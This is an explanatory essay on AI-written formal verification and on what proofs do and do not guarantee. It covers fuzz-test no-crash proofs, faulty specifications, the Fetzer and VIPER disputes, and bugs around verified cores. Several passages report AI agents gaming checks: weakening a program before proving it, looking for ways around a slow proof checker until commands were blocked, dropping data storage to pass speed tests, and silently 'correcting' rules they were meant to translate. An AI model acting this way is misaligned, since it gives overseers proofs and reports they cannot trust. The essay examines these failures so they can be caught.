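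Cheating is easier to guard against when agents may write only the proof. Axiom used AI agents to verify circuits that compute two cryptographic hash functions, and used comparator, the Lean tool described earlier, to confirm that the agents had proved the intended theorems. Comparator would not help if an agent had weakened the program and then proved the correct theorem about the weakened version.

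### What a no-crash proof covers

Smith's headline refers to verifying 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the result more precisely as bounded no-crash properties for particular tests in a modelled environment. Readers can easily miss the difference. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about AI-written proofs but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

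Some of the limits concern the environment. The model covers only single-threaded programs that include all their libraries in one file, and OpenNET notes that it leaves out hardware faults. The proofs also apply to RISC-V machine code, while most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which run different instructions. Eight days after OSS-Verify appeared, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering a complete Linux process that runs an ordinary x86 program. x86 instructions are notably harder to model, so this removes one of the more serious practical restrictions, although the framework has handled one program and has not yet been shown to handle hundreds.

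The 64-megabyte bound is less important than it looks, because someone who wants a higher one can change the number, regenerate the theorem and have the agent repeat the proof.

Lim and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which concerns the tests themselves. Programmers write fuzz tests to send varied data through a library quickly, so a test typically makes one fixed series of calls. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented library that opens a stream of bytes, reads from it and closes it. In simplified form, its reading routine is:

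```
read(stream, buffer, length):
    if stream.pos >= stream.size:
        return 0
    if length > stream.size:
        length := stream.size          the bug
    copy length bytes to buffer, starting at stream.pos
    stream.pos := stream.pos + length
    return length
```

The routine should limit `length` to the number of bytes that remain, `stream.size - stream.pos`, but it uses `stream.size` instead. The fuzz test opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. The position is zero when the test reads, so the two limits are equal. The test therefore passes on every input, and a proof that it does is valid despite the error in the routine.

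Suppose an ordinary program reads a 64-byte stream in two pieces of 40 bytes. The first read works correctly. The second starts at position 40 and copies another 40 bytes, although only 24 remain, so the program also receives 16 bytes from memory beyond the stream. Those bytes could be part of a password. This happens even though the program is using the routine as intended, to read a stream in pieces.

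A test program that called the library's routines in random order might read from a closed stream and crash. The crash would be the caller's fault, but it would make the theorem false even for a perfect library. Lim and colleagues therefore propose verification harnesses, test programs that interpret their input as a series of calls and carry out only those that the library's rules permit. A proof about such a program covers every legal order of calls, with every legal choice of arguments.

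These proofs are harder because they have to cover any number of reads. For the stream, the agent needs an invariant such as `stream.pos <= stream.size`. The corrected line preserves it because a read never moves the position past the end. If the code has the faulty line instead, the proof fails there, because the line lets a 40-byte read move the position from 40 to 80 in a 64-byte stream.

The library in the example is invented, so the example can't show how many of the 123 real libraries contain such a bug. But Lim and colleagues are right about what the theorem covers. The original proofs are still useful, but how useful depends on how a program uses the library.

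An attacker who sends a malicious file usually controls the data but not the order of the calls. The proof therefore rules out a large class of attacks on a program that calls the library in the same way as the test, but gives no guarantee for one that calls it differently. The pump's manufacturer could avoid this problem by compiling the complete dosing software into one program and proving a theorem about that program, because only the calls the software makes would then matter.

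Someone must also decide which calls are legal in a verification harness. Lim and colleagues had AI agents work out the rules from each library's code and documentation, then checked the harnesses by hand. The manual check matters because an agent that studied the faulty routine might conclude that callers may read only once, and so exclude the case that fails. The team has published harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges for AI provers.

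### Keeping people in charge of the specification

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write proofs about liblzma, the compression library behind the xz tools, while people reviewed and approved every specification. Each specification covers one C function, including which parts of memory the function may use.

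An agent could edit only its assigned proof file and could not change a definition or a theorem. If it concluded that a goal was unprovable, it had to explain why and propose an exact change to the specification. A person then decided whether to accept the change, and other agents repaired any proofs it broke. This prevents the agent writing a proof from altering the statement being proved, but it takes far more human time than converting a fuzz test.

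The proofs cover 22 functions in the decoder. The largest function has 338 lines of C, or 1,934 after macro expansion. Its proof has 183,268 lines, about 95 for each expanded line, compared with about 27 per line of C for seL4. The proofs took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days.

The agents sometimes misunderstood the tools. When a proof took too long to check, some assumed the software had failed and looked for a way around it, although the cause was an inefficient step in the proof. The team added automatic reminders and blocked certain commands.

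The work uncovered a case in which empty input makes the decoder do arithmetic on null pointers, which the C standard leaves undefined. The theorems do not prove that the functions terminate, and they assume that callers respect the specifications. They also would not have prevented the best-known attack on xz, a backdoor discovered in 2024, because the attacker exploited the release and build process rather than a memory error.

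OSS-Verify also included two experiments with richer specifications. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal account of how Python behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard version of Python. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences, about 850 if the percentage is exact, were known edge cases. The testing was useful because no proof could show that the formal account described the Python that people use.

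### Can AI systems write the specifications too?

*CLEVER*, a Lean benchmark of small problems, tests whether a system can turn a description into a formal specification, then write a program and prove that it meets such a specification. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. It proved programs correct against sound reference specifications for 87.5%, and completed the whole process for 98.1% of the entries that were self-consistent. These percentages cover different sets of problems, so they are not directly comparable.

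CLEVER's own scoring is stricter about specifications. A specification passes only if it is equivalent to the reference, and 81.3% passed on the part of the benchmark where the reference was correct. Some disagreement is expected, because a description may not say, for example, what a function should return for an empty list, and two reasonable readers could choose differently. The errors in some of the references are more telling, because the benchmark is about correctness.

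Another approach is to write one rule that generates specifications for a whole class of tasks. Theorem's *lf-lean* calls this a task-level specification generator and argues that it allows more programs to be checked without extra human effort for each one. Translation validation and OSS-Verify's conversion of fuzz tests work similarly. Theorem also argues that AI systems' ability to produce verified software is catching up with their ability to produce ordinary software. Theorem sells this kind of work, but later results also suggest that the gap is narrowing.

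The approach works only when many tasks share a requirement that someone can state once, such as "never crash," which applies to almost any program. It does not work for requirements specific to a few programs, such as "give this patient the right dose."

### What is still expensive

Writing a proof now takes far less labor than it used to. In July 2025, when AI agents were much less effective, Category Labs spent four person-weeks proving that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. Fifteen months later, OSS-Verify produced proofs for 239 programs. The earlier estimate of 128 million person-years to verify Linux is therefore a poor guide to the labor needed today.

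Writing specifications has not become easier to the same degree as writing proofs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude formalise a piece of Anthropic's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They agree that the bugs were real but point out that such a run does not establish that the code is correct, because the proofs apply only to the model and specification that the AI system wrote. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if experts remain necessary, but Lim and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their work on testing.

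Environment models also take expert effort, although one model can serve many programs. Theorem's model of RISC-V and Linux supported all 239 proofs. An error in such a model could affect every proof that relies on it.

Checking a proof takes little work compared with writing one by hand, but it can still take too much time and memory for some uses. In the liblzma project, a single file could take hours to check and use 20 gigabytes of memory on a machine with 128 processor cores. AI agents later rewrote the finished proofs, making most of the files they worked on at least 30% quicker to check. A bedside pump could check a proof the size of those for Necula and Lee's packet filters, but not one like liblzma's. A hospital or regulator could check the larger proof on a large computer and sign the approved software, but the pump would then have to rely on the signature instead of checking the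 proof itself.

Even a small edit to a library produces new machine code, so OSS-Verify has to generate a new theorem, and the agent has to adapt the old proof or write another. Lim and colleagues' list of remaining problems includes the high token cost of proofs and the lack of a way to reuse them when several programs contain the same library. The liblzma team found that adding one condition to a loop invariant could rearrange the goals that followed and break a finished proof script. An AI agent can often repair the proof, but the cost of repairs recurs with every release.

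## When the specification is not what was meant

A proof checker can confirm that the pump's software never exceeds the maximum dose, but it cannot check whether the hospital wanted anything more, because nobody has written the hospital's wishes as a formula.

A specification determines which pairs of input and output are acceptable. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines a specification as faithful if it accepts exactly the pairs that the plain-language description allows. A specification that accepts a wrong output can let a bad program pass, while one that rejects a correct output may cause a good program to fail, which wastes work but lets nothing dangerous through.

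### Weak, vacuous and wrong specifications

It is easy to leave something out, even for a task as familiar as sorting a list:

```
ensures   no item in the result is larger than the next one
```

If the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has no items out of order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input still allows a list of zeros. If every item must also come from the input, the routine can still return 1, 1, 1 for the input 3, 1, 2. The specification also has to require that each item appear as many times in the output as in the input.

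The dose limiter's specification is weak in the same way, because a limiter that always outputs zero meets it. A stricter version would require the output to equal the smaller of the request and the maximum. That defines the output completely, but it is almost identical to the program, so an engineer who had misunderstood the rule would probably make the same mistake in both. A specification is a better check when it is much simpler than the code, as it is for a fast sorting algorithm.

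An AI agent that is rewarded for speed can exploit omissions in a specification. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed its tests, and it could also have passed formal verification if nothing in the specification required storage.

A specification is vacuous if no input meets its precondition. Suppose the pump should sound an alarm when a request is below zero or above the maximum, and the author writes "and" instead of "or":

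```
requires  maximum >= 0  and  requested < 0  and  requested > maximum
ensures   alarm = on
```

No number is both below zero and above a maximum that is at least zero, so the proof has no cases to cover, and a routine that never sounds the alarm passes. Tolmach and Klaus repeat a real example from *FaithformBench* (2026), by Cornish and colleagues. An AI translator received the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45), and made x a natural number in its Lean version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

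Other specifications are wrong. If requests arrive in milligrams and the pharmacist enters the maximum in micrograms, the condition `result <= maximum` compares numbers in different units. With a maximum of 500 micrograms, the limiter would allow a request for 2 milligrams, four times the limit, and the proof of the limiter would still be valid.

### What a successful proof reveals about its statement

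Some mistakes come to light because nobody can prove the resulting statement. On the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a natural-looking Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation, it is:

```
for all natural numbers a, b, c and n:
    n >= 3  implies  a^n + b^n is not equal to c^n
```

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still compile it because it is well-formed, but a sound kernel will reject any attempted proof.

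Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are not caught this way. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses faulty translations of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, which roughly means that an unbroken curve over a closed interval has a highest point. One translation omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the theorem false. Another reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", so it means only that for every point there is one at least as high. That is true of any function, because each point is as high as itself. A prover would get stuck on the first version but prove the second immediately.

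A proof can thus be evidence against some errors in its statement, but not all. Axiom's AI system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. The definitions that give the theorem its meaning take up about 5,600 lines of Lean. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to no general family. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition had described the wrong group, the correct one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were loose enough to admit extra groups, the theorem could still be true but weaker than it looks.

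A formal statement may also be correct but not be the one that was meant. According to Xena, of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 have code that does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of the papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. Someone who knows only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily think the wrong result had been verified.

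### Is faithful translation harder than any computation?

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that a valid Lean proof may give no support to the written proof it came from. In a small example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and they asked for the same argument in Lean. The model used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the Lean proof compiled. It confirms the theorem but not the written proof, which is still wrong.

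Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. A lemma in the written proof bounds the derivatives of one function using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem is weaker because it uses five. A second bound differs in both its form and its proof. They object that the Lean proof is not a translation of the written one, but they don't dispute the theorem that Lean checked or claim that the written proof is wrong.

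DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, point out that a formal proof can fail to correspond to a written one in two ways. It may represent a different theorem, or it may follow different steps. The second failure matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the argument, but it hardly matters for a pump's safety, which depends only on what the proof establishes about the program.

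The most striking claim by Bastounis and colleagues does apply to statements. They call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem". Suppose a textbook picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which this equation has no solution in natural numbers:

```
p(n, x1, x2, ..., x9) = 0
```

The book then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then neither n nor r exists, and a faithful translator should reject the statement. To do so reliably, it must determine for any given polynomial whether n exists.

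No program can do this. For a single value of n, a program can search for a solution, but it will search forever if there is none. Deciding whether a solution exists is, in general, as hard as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Even a machine that could answer every halting question would have to try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would never finish if each one had a solution. Bastounis and colleagues construct an endless series of harder versions by adding further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n. A translator that always gave either a faithful translation or a correct refusal would have to solve all of them.

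This result has little bearing on ordinary specifications, such as those for dose limiters, which seldom define anything by whether an equation has solutions. It also concerns a translator that must handle every possible text and is not allowed to answer "I don't know". A practical translator can ask for clarification, just as a sound gate can reject a program it cannot decide about. It can also write the doubtful point into the statement as an assumption, such as "if such an n exists", for a reviewer to see. Human translators face the same difficulty, because the text itself may have no definite meaning.

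The example also contains a more ordinary danger. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution (x₁ = n and x₂ = 0), so no n fits the textbook's definition. But Mathlib's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 for an empty set. A careless translation therefore gives r = 1, and Lean accepts the equation. A pump's specification could go wrong in the same way if it used the smallest effective dose in a table and got zero for any drug missing from the table.

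### How often translations go wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could revise its work when Lean reported an error, produced 198 translations that compiled. AI judges rejected 67 of these, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 were wrong. Lean's error messages helped the agent produce many more translations that compiled, but the judges rejected nearly half of the extra ones.

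Newer models did much better. One of the judges accepted 83% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 83% of Claude Opus 5.5's. A closer review of the 54 it rejected classified only four as real translation errors, though Claude Opus 5.5 did part of that review and so was partly judging its own translations. The judges also missed some errors. In audits of older systems, human reviewers rejected about 4% of the translations that the judges had accepted. Even so, the results suggest that models have a reasonable chance of translating single statements of this kind correctly.

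Whole books are harder to formalise because each definition depends on earlier ones. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the work. One of them looked at a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, and judged that none of those statements was accurate. Other AI systems had done most of the checking of whether the Lean matched the textbooks.

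Agarwal and colleagues asked six models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-codex. They then took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-codex had written a faulty specification and found that it could write a correct program for 153 of them. Stronger models have appeared since, but the comparison shows that a model can write a program that computes the right answer and still fail to describe that answer precisely.

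### Finding mistakes in a specification

Engineers can look for mistakes in a specification in several ways, and each way finds different ones.

One way to find such mistakes is to prove sanity theorems, simple facts that should follow from the specification. For the limiter, a request of 5 with a maximum of 10 should give 5. The original specification allows any result from 0 to 10, so the attempted proof fails and shows that the specification is too weak. For the faulty alarm, trying to find one input that meets the precondition is enough. Mathematicians check a definition in a similar way when they build theory on it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis alongside a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers, which uses closely related functions. A badly wrong definition would probably have made some of that theory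 impossible to prove. The method finds only mistakes that contradict a fact someone thought to check.

Engineers can also run tests against the specification instead of the program. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a routine that must return the first position of a value in a sorted array, counting from zero, or −1 if the value is absent. Their last two tests use the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30.

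| Mistake in the specification | Test that exposes it | Effect if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| It requires each item to be larger than the last | The valid array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A program may fail whenever a value is repeated |
| It does not require a sorted array | The invalid array 3, 2, 3 | A correct binary search has no proof |
| It does not allow the answer −1 | A search for 24 with the correct answer, −1 | Correct programs have no proof |
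| It accepts any position of the value | A search for 20 with the wrong answer, 3 | A program may return the wrong position |

Specifications need to be tested on incorrect examples as well as correct ones. GPT-5.3-codex's specifications passed all the tests with valid inputs and correct outputs on 77% of the problems, but its score fell to 58% when the tests also included invalid inputs and wrong outputs. *VerusEval* (2026), a similar benchmark, gives a specification credit for rejecting a wrong output only if its precondition accepts the input. Otherwise, a vacuous specification, whose precondition accepts no inputs, would get full marks for rejecting wrong outputs.

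Broken programs are a good source of wrong outputs. Agarwal and colleagues used the wrong answers produced when Codeforces competitors attacked each other's programs with difficult inputs. Engineers can also break a program on purpose and try to prove that it still meets the specification. If the proof succeeds for a limiter that always returns zero, the specification is too weak. With AI systems to write the proofs, an engineer could try hundreds of broken versions, or ask for the least useful program that still meets the specification. This is a good way to find omissions, but it cannot show that none are left. It also works poorly if the engineer has misunderstood the requirement, because the version they consider broken may be the right one.

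A misunderstanding is more likely to be found if two people write specifications independently and a prover tries to show that they are equivalent. If the specifications differ, the failed proof may lead to an input on which they disagree, and someone can ask the hospital which answer is right. The *CLEVER* (2025) benchmark grades AI-written specifications in this way. The proof can be hard to find even when the specifications are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of translations that the judges had accepted, and their automatic method proved 113 equivalent and left 70 undecided. Two people may also misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, just as independent programmers tend to fail on the same inputs.

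Someone has to read the specification, which can be long. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a separate Lean file that imports only Mathlib, but stating the Hodge conjecture currently requires more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* that a statement's meaning also depends on conventions that the source never spells out. A reader may notice a missing requirement that nobody thought to test, but readers do not always agree. In one of Zhang and colleagues' audits, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations.

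### Specifications written by AI systems

AI systems sometimes correct a text while translating it, even when told to keep its errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often a student's small slip had stopped the Lean version from compiling, and the system fixed the slip. If a hospital's dosing rule contained an error, a system like this could turn it into a sensible rule that nobody had approved, when it should have reported the error.

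To test whether translators preserve meaning, *FaithformBench* alters correct steps to make them false. If Lean can prove the translation of a false step, the translator must have changed its meaning. All four specially trained translators in the test often corrected the false steps, and general-purpose models did this much less often.

A faulty program can also mislead the AI system that writes its specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models had written for incorrect programs. Of the specifications that accepted the faulty code, more than half did so because the model had followed the code's mistake, rather than because it had required too little. The share was 82% for GPT-5.5. The obvious precaution is to have a system that has not seen the code write the specification from the requirements alone.

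A second AI system is useful as a reviewer but should not make the final decision. When GPT-5.3-codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. Plausible text can also hide a large error. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to specify the version of Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent, that the program Etcd uses. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

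The people who know what a program should do often cannot read formal logic. A pharmacist can still say whether a requested dose of 5, with a maximum of 10, should ever result in a dose of 0. AI systems could look for such cases by writing several specifications and finding inputs for which they allow different outputs. The pharmacist could then settle the meaning of a specification without reading it, as long as a person can recognise the right answer in each case. This is much easier for doses than for harm to people in general.

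## When the machine and the world differ from the model

Even if the hospital's specification is right and the limiter provably meets it, the pump can still give an overdose. The proof covers only the numbers in the program, and a worn motor can push out more liquid than the program requested.

### Fetzer's argument

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer used this difference to argue against program verification. He distinguished algorithms, which are abstract objects, from programs running on a machine, which are physical processes. Mathematicians can prove facts about abstract objects, but people can learn how a physical process behaves only from experience, which never gives the certainty of a proof. He concluded that a completely reliable way of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

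Ten computer scientists replied with an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), which called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They denied that the field had ever promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had promised one in substance, if not in those words. He did not think verification was useless, but he thought nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee what a machine will do.

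Other replies, which the logician Jon Barwise summarises in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), dealt with the argument itself. Bevier, Smith and Young analysed the machine down to its logic gates. They admitted that physical gates do not always behave as their formulas describe, but argued that anyone who considers this gap fatal must also give up physics. Dobson and Randell thought that both sides claimed too much. In their view, nobody can ever prove that a program will execute correctly, and a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

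Barwise blamed a habit of confusing a mathematical model with the thing it describes. Hoare had written in 1969 that deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". Barwise pointed out that an environment can be either the actual surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer is right if it means the actual surroundings, while Hoare is right if it means the description. In Hoare's case, the result is only as useful as the description is accurate.

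For the pump, the guarantee comes in two parts, which need different kinds of support:

```
the pump behaves as the model describes        tests, measurements, experience
if it does, no dose exceeds the maximum        proof
```

Both sides can agree on this. Fetzer later wrote in an online discussion that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. The remaining question is how well the models fit, which no philosophical argument can settle. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, because people design computers to follow simple rules.

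### The VIPER dispute

In the 1980s a British defence laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, tried to extend a proof as far as possible towards a physical chip. Its microprocessor, VIPER, was meant for weapons, aircraft and other safety-critical uses. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, describes the plan. The designers wrote four descriptions of the chip, each more detailed than the last, and intended to prove that each one correctly implemented the one above it. This is how far they had got by 1989:

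```
the designers' intentions
      |    no proof possible
A     effect of each instruction
      |    machine-checked proof
B     steps for carrying out an instruction
      |    unfinished proof
C     main components
      |    simulation and informal checks
D     logic gates
      |    no proof possible
the physical chip
```

Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge produced the machine-checked part. John Cullyer, who led the VIPER team, had outlined it on paper in three weeks. Cohn's version took six months and more than a million inference steps. Cohn stopped work on the next part in May 1988, after seven million steps, judging that finishing it would take much more work of little research interest.

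By then VIPER was on sale. The technical press reported that mathematicians had proved it free of design faults, and a defence minister told Parliament that he expected to see it in critical equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard (1988)). Cohn warned that people might take such claims to mean that the design could not fail, and that this misunderstanding could be catastrophic. According to a *Computer Weekly* article reprinted in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990), Charter Technologies, the small firm that sold VIPER's software tools, said it did not see Cohn's report until mid-1989. An Australian company using the chip to control railway crossings threatened to sue.

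Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt then reviewed the proof for NASA. They accepted only the link between A and B as a formal proof, and concluded that the team had simulated VIPER intensively and checked it informally but had not verified it. Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of a draft of their report.

In January 1991 Charter took the Ministry of Defence to the High Court. Nobody had found a bug in the chips, but Charter complained, among other things, that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by calling the design proved. The ministry contested this, and Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

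The claim about VIPER failed in the middle of the diagram, where more work could have completed the proof, and not because of the gaps at the top and bottom. The designers knew about both of those gaps. The top one lies between what they intended and what they specified, and the bottom one is the gap that Fetzer's argument concerns. Because of the bottom one, they had two manufacturers make the chip by different processes, so that one copy could check another. A buyer who hears that a system is "proved correct" therefore has to ask which links have proofs, as well as what lies beyond them.

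### Bugs around a verified core

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, even if some crash. The study found 16 bugs in more than eight months, but none in the protocols the servers use to coordinate. Those protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and they are where many bugs occur in mature systems without proofs.

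Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the mostly unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi deleted its old backup before it safely wrote the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's proof assumed a network that never loses or repeats a message, but its servers communicated by a method that can do both. One crash came from a function that Verdi's developers had verified. The proof assumed unlimited memory, but the function ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

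Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could lead the tools to accept an incorrect program. The last two were in specifications. IronFleet's servers ignored duplicate requests, but the specification did not require them to. Acting on a repeated "give 5 milligrams" would double a dose. Fonseca and colleagues removed the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the altered system still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission, and added a comment to the code.

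Three prototypes are a small sample, and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed. Still, IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three, and it was the only one in which the search found no shim bugs.

An attack can succeed even when the verified part and its specification are both right. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network, the two exchange four messages to agree on a secret key. Researchers proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms that each side is genuine. Years later, in 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that leaves both properties intact. The attacker blocks the phone's last reply, so the network sends its previous message again. The phone then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter that numbers its packets.

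The counter matters because Wi-Fi encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the packet's number. If a number comes up twice, so does the stream:

```
packet 1  xor  stream  =  recording 1
packet 2  xor  stream  =  recording 2

recording 1  xor  recording 2  =  packet 1  xor  packet 2
```

Combining the two recordings with xor, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ, cancels the stream, so an attacker who can guess one packet can work out the other. The proofs did not cover this attack because their model of the handshake ended once the two sides shared a key. It left out when, or how often, the phone should install that key.

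Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits something that models of programs usually leave out, namely time. Take this code, in which `length` is the size of the array `data`:

```
if i < length:
    x := data[i]
    y := table[x]
```

A modern processor can read past the end of `data` even though it is easy to prove that this program never does. The processor guesses the result of the comparison, runs the next two lines in advance, and restores the program's variables if the guess was wrong. By then it may have read a secret byte beyond the array and used it to look up an entry in `table`. That entry stays in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker who times a read of each entry can tell which one is in the cache, and so learns the secret byte.

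Papers on recent proofs often state this limit. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote the internal specifications and proofs for a widely used library in 11.4 hours, for $467. The library's developers had needed three people and five months. The proofs cover what the library computes, but not how long it takes or what else an observer could measure.

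In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz error in Lean's kernel, found a bug in a compression library that ten AI agents had written in Lean. The agents had proved that decompressing a compressed file smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how he removed the theorems, so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and had Claude attack the library over a weekend. In about 106 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found that the ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs, could crash on a 156-byte file that listed an impossibly large size for its contents.

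The other discovery was a bug in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, including some for its own records. If a file's header gives n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number a 64-bit word can hold, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reads the file into a 23-byte space and overwrites whatever comes after it. This is the same kind of overflow as in the binary search, but it occurred in code that the proof relied on and did not cover.

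### The argument over verified cryptography

In February 2026 a public dispute began over how companies describe these limits. Cryspen, which maintains the partly verified cryptographic library libcrux, had advertised "the highest level of assurance". In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda had reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces this to unverified fallback code for an instruction that some processors lack. It also criticizes Cryspen for fixing the error without announcing it.

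*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unproved code. In one of the nine, the library stored a message counter as a 32-bit number, although the standard allows the counter to reach 2⁹⁶ − 1, and checked it against a limit that a 32-bit number could never reach. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would have silently returned to zero and repeated earlier numbers, the same failure that KRACK forces on a phone.

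The other four were in the specifications and proofs. One was a wrong constant in the formula that a decompression routine was supposed to match. Another, according to Symbolic Software (2026), was an incorrect description of a processor's multiplication instruction. It made an axiom false, and a proof that relies on a false axiom does not establish its conclusion.

Cryspen's co-founder replied in February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He agrees that verified libraries have bugs and that precise documentation matters, and reports that Cryspen has started revising its own documentation. His best evidence is an older library, HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use. In nine years its developers twice found errors in its specifications, and users more often found errors in 1,800 lines of unproved support code. The large verified components had no known bugs.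 He wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code either, but Symbolic Software published three that same day, including the wrong constant.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The program users run can be correct even if the specification contains a wrong constant, so Bhargavan's statement could be literally true of that program. But a proof that code matches the wrong formula is no evidence that it follows the standard, and customers thought they were getting assurance that it does. Cryspen fixed two of the reported faults in March, which supports the critics on substance. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, whose developers documented more clearly what they had proved. In both Kobeissi's list and that of Fonseca and colleagues, about 69% of the bugs were outside the specifications, proofs and verification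 tools. Neither list is a random sample, but both suggest looking first at the code around the proof.

### Compiler errors as a weapon

Compiler errors seldom break a provably correct program by accident, but an attacker may be able to choose where one takes effect. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) studies this danger in zero-knowledge virtual machines. Such a machine runs a compiled program and produces a short proof that this exact program gave a certain output, so others can check the result without running the program again. If the compiler made a mistake, the machine produces a valid proof of a wrong answer.

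Researchers collected 88 known errors in the compiler for the Rust language. Of these, 48 led to wrong outputs in small test programs on a machine called SP1. To measure accidental harm, the researchers built 13 existing programs with faulty and repaired versions of the compiler. In 447 of 552 comparisons, the two compiled programs were identical. In the rest, they had the same code or agreed on every input tried.

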